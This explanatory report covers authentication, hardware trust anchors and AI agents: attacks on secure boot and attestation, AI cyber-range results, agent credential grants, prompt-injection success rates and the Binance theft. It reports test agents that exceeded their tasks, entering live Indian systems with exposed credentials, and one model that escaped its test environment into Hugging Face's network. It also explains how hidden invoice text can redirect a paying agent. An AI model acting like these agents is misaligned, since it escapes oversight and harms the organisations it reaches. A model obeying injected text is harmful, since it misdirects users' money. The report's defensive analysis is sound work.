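This would make it expensive for one attacker to pass off thousands of AI agents as separate people, such as helpful contributors to free software. It would not stop the frauds in this section, because the perpetrators were human and could have obtained credentials honestly. People can also sell or lend their credentials, or give them to an AI agent, and this is hard to detect because the system protects honest users' privacy.

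The credentials could also exclude people and give issuers power over them. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and they would be shut out if websites required a credential based on such proof. An issuer could refuse people because it dislikes them or because a government pressed it to. Adler and colleagues therefore recommend several issuers, but a person could then collect a credential from each, which would weaken the limit of one per person.

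Biometric checks raise different objections from document checks. People can't change their irises if the data leaks, as they could change a password. The company World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had gathered from Kenyans.

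## How much protection does special-purpose hardware give?

Passkeys on security keys, device-bound sessions and the signing systems of certificate authorities (CAs) all rely on hardware that keeps a private key away from ordinary software, which makes the key hard to steal. But an intruder who controls a computer that is allowed to use the key usually doesn't need to steal it.

### What the hardware promises

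A computer gets a signature from a hardware security module (HSM) by sending it the digest of a message. The private key stays inside the HSM, so an intruder who copies every file on that computer doesn't get the key.

A security key does the same for one person, and it signs only after someone touches it. Malware can't do that, so it can't use the key to log in to a hundred services while the owner is asleep.

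Secure boot lets a machine start only signed software. On most PCs, the UEFI firmware, which runs first when the power comes on, enforces this. The firmware holds a list of accepted signers and programs and a list of forbidden ones, and checks the next program against both before starting it. A platform key, normally the manufacturer's, controls who may change the lists. These checks matter because malware that starts before the operating system can hide from security programs that start later.

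Remote attestation lets a chip sign a statement of what it is running. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how this works on AMD's servers, where a customer rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others:

1. The virtual machine asks the server's security processor for a report.
2. The security processor writes down the machine's configuration, a hash of the memory it started with and the version of the chip's own firmware. It signs the report with a key unique to that chip.
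3. The customer checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends at AMD's root key.
4. If the report matches what the customer expected, the customer sends the machine its confidential data.

### Theft and misuse

None of this hardware can distinguish the owner's requests from those of an intruder using the owner's computer, as the DigiNotar break-in showed. An HSM usually receives only a short digest of the file to be signed, which doesn't show whether the file is a routine update or malware.

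| Hardware | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HSM | Copying the key | An authorised but compromised computer requests signatures |
| Security key | Copying the key, or using it with nobody present | The owner touches it for a request that malware has swapped |
| Secure boot | Starting unsigned software | A signed program with a flaw lets an attacker in |
| Remote attestation | Lying about which software started | An intruder takes over that software later |

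ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) describes 11 old Microsoft-signed boot programs with known weaknesses that the security company found. Attackers could copy one onto any PC that accepted Microsoft's certificate for other companies' boot software, and use it to run unsigned code despite Secure Boot.

Preventing theft is still worthwhile because a stolen key works anywhere until somebody notices and revokes it, whereas an intruder can misuse a key kept in hardware only while they can reach the device. The device can also limit and count requests. If a publisher signs about three updates a week, an HSM limited to five signatures a week would leave an intruder very few, and the publisher could compare the count with its list of releases. But a signature made during the break-in stays valid after the intruder has gone, and a single malicious update can reach thousands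 of customers, as happened with SolarWinds.

### PKfail, 2024

Secure boot depends on the manufacturer keeping the platform key private. Researchers at Binarly, a firmware-security company, found a platform key labelled "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK" (Binarly, 2025). AMI, which supplies firmware to many PC makers, had provided such keys for testing, but some makers shipped products without replacing them.

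The private half of one test key had also leaked. *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a report that someone published it on GitHub in December 2022, though Binarly dates the leak to 2023. More than 200 device models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro relied on that key. *PKfail* (Security Boulevard, 2024) counts 813 products across all the untrusted test keys. An attacker with the leaked private key and access to a machine that relied on it could make the machine accept malware at startup, even with secure boot on.

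According to Candid.Technology, more than 10% of the firmware files in Binarly's collection had an untrusted platform key, and the affected releases ran from May 2012 to June 2024. Binarly then let the public upload firmware for checking. *PKfail* (2024), a conference talk on the results, reports untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 files, or about 8%. Neither sample was random, but the two rates are similar.

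Security Boulevard relays advice that manufacturers should create and keep platform keys in HSMs. That would protect a manufacturer's own key from leaking, but the manufacturers in this case had never created their own keys. Searching the finished firmware for "DO NOT TRUST" would have caught the keys labelled with those words.

### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards, 2017

Some chips protected their keys well but had generated weak ones. An RSA key pair, a very common type, starts with two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. Their product, *N* = *pq*, goes into the public key, which is secure only if nobody can work out *p* and *q* from *N*. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that finding such primes takes a lot of computation for the small chip in a smart card, so manufacturers sped it up. The shortcut in chips from Infineon, a German company, gave the primes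 a hidden pattern that made them far easier to work out.

The flaw is known as ROCA. *Vulnerable RSA generation CVE-2017-15361*, the disclosure by CRoCS, the Czech research group that found it, says that an attacker could compute the private key from the public key alone at commonly used key lengths. The attacker therefore didn't need to hold the card or get past its defences. Chips made as early as 2012 had the flaw.

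Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) reports that the government decided to update 760,000 cards after reassessing the threat. Other researchers had by then announced an improvement that made the attack more than ten times as efficient in some cases. Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and began issuing new certificates for them, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Officials said they had no evidence of misuse, but misuse would have been hard to spot because a signature made with a key computed by an attacker would look exactly like the cardholder's.

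### Attacks on confidential computing, 2025

Confidential computing is meant to let customers use a rented server without trusting its administrators. The processor runs the customer's program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory it encrypts, and uses remote attestation to prove this.

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on this protection: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each used a small device fitted to the server's memory. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two affected an older generation of its server chips, and TEE.fail extended WireTap to newer ones. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues say their equipment costs under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 for an earlier setup, and that a hobbyist could build it.

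The attacks worked because the chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so someone watching the memory can learn from the repetitions. An earlier design for ordinary PCs varied the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues call the change a step backwards, made to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

TEE.fail showed that an unprotected machine can produce a valid attestation report. The team extracted an attestation key from an Intel server whose status was fully up to date, which let them sign false reports for programs running with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check, which covers the processors that run AI models, by presenting a report from a different computer. The applications they defeated this way included a front end for a language model.

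### Is physical access a fair exclusion?

The chip makers replied that they had never promised to withstand physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because such attacks are out of scope. Intel said the research did not change its position either. A technical paper from Intel (2026) lists full protection of memory against software attacks, but only partial protection or none against physical ones. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that the company chose to mitigate anyway.

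Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and is mainly worried about hackers and other customers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. The bank still has to trust the cloud company's guards and technicians, though.

Assuming that an attacker has no physical access to the hardware is unreasonable when the machine's owner is the party being checked. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let any computer join, wherever it is, if it presents a valid attestation. A regulator that wanted an AI company to prove what its servers were running would have the same problem, because the company would have physical access to them. Some networks have responded by checking that a chip is in a known data centre, or by accepting only listed chips. Whoever confirms the location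 then becomes another trust anchor.

### What software can reach without hands

An AI agent that can act only through software can't install a device in a server or touch a security key. But several recent failures of special-purpose hardware did not require physical access.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores keys and signs attestations in most modern PCs, sometimes as a separate chip and sometimes as firmware. In August 2026, the industry body behind the TPM disclosed flaws in the TPM reference code. Software with privileged access could exploit these flaws to forge attestations, according to *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws.

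Shen and Qin went further on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with the company's current form of confidential computing. Using software alone, they extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD had designed the system so that a break in old firmware wouldn't let anyone sign reports for newer firmware, but an attacker with this secret can forge a report for any version. The attack requires full control of the server's own software, which confidential computing is supposed to withstand.

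| Weakness | What an attacker needs | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| ROCA | The public key | Forged signatures |
| Network-startup flaw (2026) | Network access while the machine starts | Unsigned software at startup |
| PKfail | The leaked key and access to the machine | Unsigned software at startup |
| TPM flaws (2026) | Privileged software access | Forged attestations |
| Milan (2026) | Control of the server's software | Forged attestations |
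| TEE.fail | A device fitted inside the machine | Forged attestations and stolen keys |

The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that a review system built on Google's Gemini found the network-startup flaw in May, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in September. The flaw was in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use for their firmware. Google's engineers used it in a laboratory to start an unsigned operating system with secure boot still on. An attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine while it is loading its operating system over a network. To do more than crash the machine, the attacker also needs to know its exact firmware version.

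This is strong evidence that models can find flaws people have missed in the software beneath secure boot. It is weaker evidence that an agent could carry out the whole attack, because Google's engineers built the demonstration.

### Could an agent borrow someone's hands?

None of these attacks involved an AI agent recruiting a person, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. An agent with money could hire a technician, or it could persuade an employee that the work was routine. People do sometimes handle hardware for distant employers with bad intentions, as Christina Chapman did when she kept laptops running at home for North Korean workers. TEE.fail was inexpensive and required only modest skill, so an agent would also have more potential helpers to choose from.

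The barrier would still offer some protection. A helper has to get into the building, may be caught on camera and could go to prison. They may also ask questions or call the police. Software can try to exploit the same flaw on thousands of machines in an hour, but attacking each guarded server requires a visit. Data centres can make a visit harder to arrange by requiring two people for any work on a server and having them confirm the order with someone they already know.

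Restricting physical access to a server protects that server substantially, but it protects attestation in general only weakly. An attacker can forge an attestation with a key extracted from any genuine chip, including one in their own machine. A service that relies on attestation should therefore also check which chip signed the report and where that chip is.

### Why repair is slow

Some parts of a chip can't change after it leaves the factory. On many Intel-based PCs, a feature called Boot Guard checks the firmware before secure boot begins. The manufacturer burns the hash that anchors this check into the hardware, so it can't simply replace a leaked key. This is why current devices are still vulnerable to leaks from years ago, according to Binarly (2025). The weakness behind TEE.fail is also in the hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update couldn't change how existing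 processors encrypt memory. A full repair therefore requires new processors, and replacing them across a large fleet of servers can take years.

Firmware can be updated, but each update has to pass through several companies. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists fixes sent to PC makers between 8 May and 19 August 2026, the last of them eight days after the public disclosure. Each PC maker then has to prepare an update for each model, and the owner has to install it. Many owners never update firmware, and some old models no longer receive updates.

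Revoking a bad boot program can also take months. ESET reported the 11 programs on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June, 113 days later. A PC that hasn't installed the new list of forbidden programs will still start them.

AI can speed up part of this work. Anthropic's model also wrote a fix for the network-startup flaw, along with tests and versions for older releases, and the company's researchers checked them. The affected code had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. But Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. The maintainers disclosed the flaw on 22 October, and at the start of December hardware makers were still releasing the updates for one hardware model at a time.

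## What have AI agents done against networks and security software?

AI agents have taken over a carefully defended simulated company network without human help. Criminals and state-backed groups already use agents against real organisations, and some agents have entered real systems without permission while being tested. The real intrusions mostly relied on exposed passwords, keys and tokens, whereas the agents in the simulation had to find weaknesses that nobody had planted.

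### The AI Security Institute's network tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports the results from its hardest range so far.

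Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network's protections included a single login for many services, a separate workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models started without login credentials, and AISI gave them only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems.

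OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's record is unlikely to be luck, because if its true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time.

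AISI had reported a much weaker result in April, on an easier range called The Last Ones. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete that range's 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
| Defences | Weak | Many standard good practices |
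| Route planted for the model to find | Yes | No |
| Active defenders | None | None |
| Best model tested | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Complete takeovers | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had raised the April score to 6 of 10 by May. The table doesn't show a rate of progress, because the two ranges differ and AISI could not quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. GPT-5.6 Sol can be compared more directly with two models that the same company finished a few months later, because all three were tested on the same network. However, AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

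### What made the test easier or harder

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results do not reflect public use. Automated protection ran on the simulated machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively began as attackers with a foothold. AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately next time.

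Two other limits Zorz lists matter especially for authentication. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that isolates login secrets, because it didn't work well on simulated machines. The network also had no cloud identity provider, although most organisations use one, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on the login services that companies such as Microsoft and Google run.

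On the other hand, the models had no internet access and no human to guide them. AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better tools or a person steering the agent could improve on these results, and considers its findings a lower bound.

The two Astra models also formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

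The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware rather than a simulated company. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite.

### Flaws in the software that checks identity

Models have also found flaws in the programs that carry out authentication. OpenSSL is a free library that many servers use to check certificates and set up secure connections. In January 2026 its developers fixed 12 flaws in one release, all found by the security company AISLE using AI. The flaw that models from Google and Anthropic found in firmware beneath secure boot also has a fix, but hardware makers were still passing the fix on to customers in December.

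Both cases involve mistakes in software. AI results against the mathematics of signatures are a separate matter.

Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, or 1,400 out of every 100,000. That share has stayed roughly level, and if it remains the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws will double too.

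VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the reports were probably recent, and volunteers maintain much of this software in their spare time.

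### Attackers who use agents

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that as late as September, officials had seen record numbers of patches but no comparable rise in attacks. But by 24 November, the NCSC was describing "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* that attackers had used AI agents against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. (A Trump administration executive order tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Much of the warning concerns ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model run security tests on a network. Its developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading.

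Credentials are central to the FBI's account. The agents reused credentials as they discovered them, and the attackers took over service accounts and tokens, which programs use to log in to other programs. These logins blend in with normal activity because software logs in all day without a person present. The attackers also tried common passwords against many accounts and read Certificate Transparency logs, which can reveal websites their owners have forgotten.

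Skinner (2026) noted in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or suspects and announced no arrests. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that in the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the agents. CISA says it has responded to "numerous" incidents of this kind, but it doesn't give a number or separate attempts from successful break-ins.

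Agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations in an attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise. Microsoft attributes the attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state. As with Drift in 2025, the attackers got into customers' systems through logins that a supplier's software held, in this case by taking over identities belonging to ConnectWise's applications. They sometimes gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The FBI's earlier alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), also describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

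### Agents that exceeded their tasks

In other cases, agents broke in without being asked to. CERT-In, India's national cyber agency, reported on 15 October that AI agents under test had gone beyond their assigned tasks and entered the live systems of Indian organisations. The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) says the agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

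The agents got in with credentials that people had left in public code and settings files, and through cloud accounts with more permissions than they needed. Agents also found and reused the same exposed credential in separate operations. None of the organisations noticed. CERT-In learned of the cases because the AI companies reviewed their own records and reported what they found. A login system can't detect that a program with a valid credential has strayed from an unrelated task.

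CERT-In did not name the companies or say how many organisations were affected. In the same notice, it described a criminal campaign that it treated as separate. The criminals used agents to cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. When victims fixed only some of the problems, the criminals returned within days and on a larger scale.

The Indian cases were not isolated. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

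The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, was more serious and involved two OpenAI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an AI under test that discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's working network. Booz Allen, an American contractor, sells cyber services and is not a first-hand source, so its description of the case as a complete autonomous attack deserves some caution, though any escape means that the barrier around the test had failed.

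| Case | Who set the task | Did the agent exceed it? | Part played by credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI warning, December | Criminals and state-backed groups | Not reported | Agents reused credentials they found; attackers took over service accounts and tokens |
| CERT-In notice, criminal campaign | Criminals seeking money | Not reported | Exposed keys and weak logins were among the weaknesses |
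| CERT-In notice, tests | People testing the agents | Yes | Exposed credentials and excessive permissions let the agents in |
| Hugging Face, July | People testing the models | Yes | Booz Allen's summary mentions new vulnerabilities, not credentials |

Removing an exposed key protects against both criminals who use agents and agents that stray from their task without their owners knowing. Arresting a criminal or closing an account with an AI company does nothing to stop an agent that strays.

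### Is ordinary security practice enough?

One view is that agents mainly make familiar attacks cheaper and faster, so organisations should properly follow the security practices they already know. The best support comes from people who respond to real attacks. On 24 November the NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). CERT-In also found ordinary weaknesses behind both the criminal campaign and the test incidents, and CISA says the new tools have changed the tempo of attacks but not the techniques. The NCSC adds that current tools are easy to detect because they are noisy, though later ones may be quieter.

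The opposing view is that AI agents' speed and original research change which defences are worth relying on. Zero Energy is the strongest evidence for this, because it followed many of the practices that agencies recommend. A week after its reassuring post, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's advice to patch systems exposed to the internet "within hours (rather than days)", and its warning that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. The agency thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards. It cautions that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

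The NCSC's two posts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different models. The NCSC attributes the autumn attacks partly to cheap open models and illegally resold access, whereas AISI tested some of the most capable models with their safeguards off. Open models trail the best ones by about four to six months, so the NCSC expects them to have comparable hacking ability during 2027. That forecast could be too early or too late. AISI warned earlier this year that its measurements of the gap did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

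For now, the case for ordinary practice fits the known attacks better, but it understates the problem for defences that depend on somebody reacting. If an attacker can go from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, a security team that cancels a stolen token the next morning is too late. The CAs in the September registry hijacks took more than a day to revoke the false certificates, which would also have been too slow. Chrome's block on the eMudhra keys would have been fast enough, but few organisations can respond that quickly.

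Some defences don't depend on a quick reaction. A passkey won't work on a fake site however fast the attacker moves, and a token that expires after ten minutes is of little use to someone who finds it in old code. The FBI similarly advises replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones limited to a specific task, and revoking compromised credentials automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. Automatic revocation will sometimes cut off legitimate programs by mistake, so organisations will be tempted to switch it off for the systems they most need to keep running, which are often the ones an attacker wants.

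The NCSC's David Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because autonomous defences are not mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose agent fails on one company can try another, while a mistake by a defender's agent may shut down the defender's own payroll.

### Certificate authorities and protected keys

None of this shows that an agent could take a signing key from a well-run certificate authority. To prove they controlled Zero Energy's research systems, the models had to obtain a hash of an administrator's password, which is stored data that an intruder can copy. An intruder can't copy a key out of an HSM in the same way, and an agent can't reach an offline root key without a person's help.

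The result is more relevant to the computers around the HSM. An agent that can take over a network like DigiNotar's could request signatures as the intruders there did, unless the CA separates its issuing computers from the rest, requires approval from more than one person, and has staff watching for unusual requests. Zero Energy had nobody watching, so it doesn't show how well an agent would do against such a CA.

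OpenAI classes both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its scale, and AISI's results support that rating. One way for a model to reach this level is to be able to develop working attacks on many hardened real-world critical systems. Another is to be able to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. AISI's evidence concerns the second ability, and the rating alone doesn't establish the first. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, which suggests limits to its abilities, but that is one company's test of the older model.

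An HSM also runs its own software, and models have found flaws that experts had missed for years in other security software. A direct test would give an agent network access to a realistic copy of a CA, including its HSMs, approval rules and security staff, and check whether the agent could obtain an unauthorised signature.

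## What changes when AI agents hold credentials of their own?

Companies also give logins to their own agents, which use them to answer customers, change code or pay bills. Such an agent is an insider with valid tokens, so even a perfect identity check would let it in. The danger is that it then makes a mistake or follows an instruction from someone with no right to give one. A service that deals with agents therefore needs to check whose authority an agent is acting on and what its limits are, as well as which agent it is.

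Ordinary logins set few limits. An employee's token usually allows everything the employee may do, and the employer relies on training, common sense and the fear of dismissal to prevent misuse. These safeguards work less well on software that can make thousands of requests before anyone checks. In August 2026 Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, launched a service that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on customers' accounts. According to the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-generated summary, the service has no built-in loss limit, so customers who want one must set it themselves.

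### Paying an invoice

Suppose Maria, who runs a small company, asks an AI agent to pay a printer's invoice for £1,200. Her agent doesn't make payments itself, so it passes the job to an accounting firm's agent. That agent asks the bank for the transfer, and the bank has to decide whether to make it.

The easiest arrangement is for the agents to use Maria's token. Her agent gives a copy to the accounting firm's agent, which presents it to the bank. The bank can verify that the token is genuine and belongs to Maria's account, but it can't tell whether the request came from Maria, one of the agents or a thief. If Maria can pay out £50,000 a day, anyone with the token can too. If she suspects one of the agents, she has to cancel the token, which stops both agents and logs her out.

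Alternatively, each agent can have its own identity, meaning its own pair of keys and a certificate, and receive a grant, which is a signed statement of what it may do:

1. Maria logs in to the bank and approves a grant that lets her agent pay £1,200 to the printer's account, once, within the next hour. The bank signs the grant, which includes the agent's public key.
2. Her agent requests a second grant for the accounting firm's agent. The bank checks that this grant allows nothing that the first one doesn't, and limits it to ten minutes.
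3. The accounting firm's agent sends the bank its grant and a payment request signed with its own private key. A thief who copied the grant couldn't use it without that key.
4. The bank checks the signatures, the payee, the amount and the time, and confirms that nobody has already used the grant. It then makes the payment and records which agent requested it.

| | Borrowed token | Own identity and narrow grant |
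|---|---|---|
| What the bank can verify | The token belongs to Maria's account | Maria approved this payee and amount, and this agent is the one asking |
| What the accounting firm's agent can verify | The token works | Maria's approval covers this payment |
| What Maria can verify afterwards | Somebody paid the printer in her name | Which agent requested the payment, and under which grant |
| The most a thief could move | £50,000 a day, to any account | £1,200, to the printer |

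Maria has to take some time to approve the narrow grant. If she pays 200 invoices a month, she will probably prefer one grant that covers all her usual suppliers for the month, but a misled agent could do more damage with it. The bank also can't tell whether the printer delivered anything, or whether Maria read the grant before she approved it.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Maria's agent has to read the invoice, and somebody may have added a line telling AI agents to pay a different account. This is called prompt injection, where a model obeys text in a document or web page as if its user had written it.

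Prompt injection is a failure of authentication inside the model. The developer's rules, Maria's request and the invoice all reach the model as one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's request more weight than a document. But none of the text is signed, and the model can't check who wrote a particular sentence. It has to infer from context which instructions to follow, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

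Signing the documents would help only a little. Software outside the model could check the printer's signature on the invoice, but an intruder might have used the printer's account, or the printer might have pasted in text from elsewhere. An agent also can't ignore every instruction in a document, because people often want it to follow some of them, such as the notes on filling in a tax form.

Restricting what a misled model can do is more promising. In one design, a model that sees only Maria's request plans the steps. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the invoice and returns only the amount and the account number. Text hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change the account number. Maria's grant protects against that if she got the printer's account number from somewhere other than the invoice.

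### How often do models fall for it?

Leading models resist most attempts. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of attempts hidden in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one in 35 hidden attacks therefore succeeded. If real attacks succeeded equally often, someone who sent a tampered invoice to 1,000 companies' agents would mislead about 29 of them.

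Anthropic's models have also improved. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog citing the same document, 0.41% of attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the attackers could adapt to the model's responses.

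A single percentage can mislead because an attacker can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a 2025 model by number of attempts, and VentureBeat gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in the same way. The tests differed, so the table doesn't show which model is safer.

| Model | Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
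|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |

With extra safeguards, the last figure fell to 57.1%. The same model was never misled in the coding test, but it was usually misled eventually when it worked through a screen.

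The Opus 4.5 results also suggest that some tasks are much safer than others. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, so the attacks probably kept failing on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others. A company can't tell from the average which kind of task its agent will face.

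Good scores on a fixed set of attacks can also be misleading. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this product that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time, on a small sample. Both results can be correct because the firm tested the attacks in its collection, while Rehberger looked for one outside it.

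PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though the company has a commercial interest in the problem. Even the lowest published attack success rates are too high for a model's own judgement to be the only safeguard on a payment.

### The Binance theft, October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, possibly the largest financial theft ever. The exchange published an initial report five days later. The timeline below combines the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *Binance*, with Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026).

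| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who else was on the team. |
| September | A second engineer, who was looking for a new job, had several interviews with a company that didn't exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. |
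| 20 October | The attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. |
| 29 October | Working from one developer's computer with the other's stolen credentials, they ran a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. |

The attackers took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, and were still removing other currencies nearly four hours later. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI and the US Secret Service blame the North Korean group TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies responsibility.

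Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the Binance attackers used old methods and that only the victim's AI was new. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps: a tampered tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to install software. "None of it required a model," Segal says. On this view, companies have worried about what attackers can do with AI and neglected what attackers can do with the companies' own AI tools.

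The argument fits the published timeline, but Segal's further claim that this is the first large incident to raise the question publicly is debatable. In August 2025, the malware in the Nx packages had already used victims' own AI tools to search for valuable files, though it did far less damage.

The press accounts also don't make clear what the Binance tool did. The attackers may have misled it with injected text, or used access that it already had. The theft is therefore weak evidence about prompt injection, but better evidence for limits that apply regardless of who makes the request. If the signing service had capped withdrawals at a fixed amount per hour, a valid login would have been much less useful to the thieves, provided that the same login couldn't also raise the cap.

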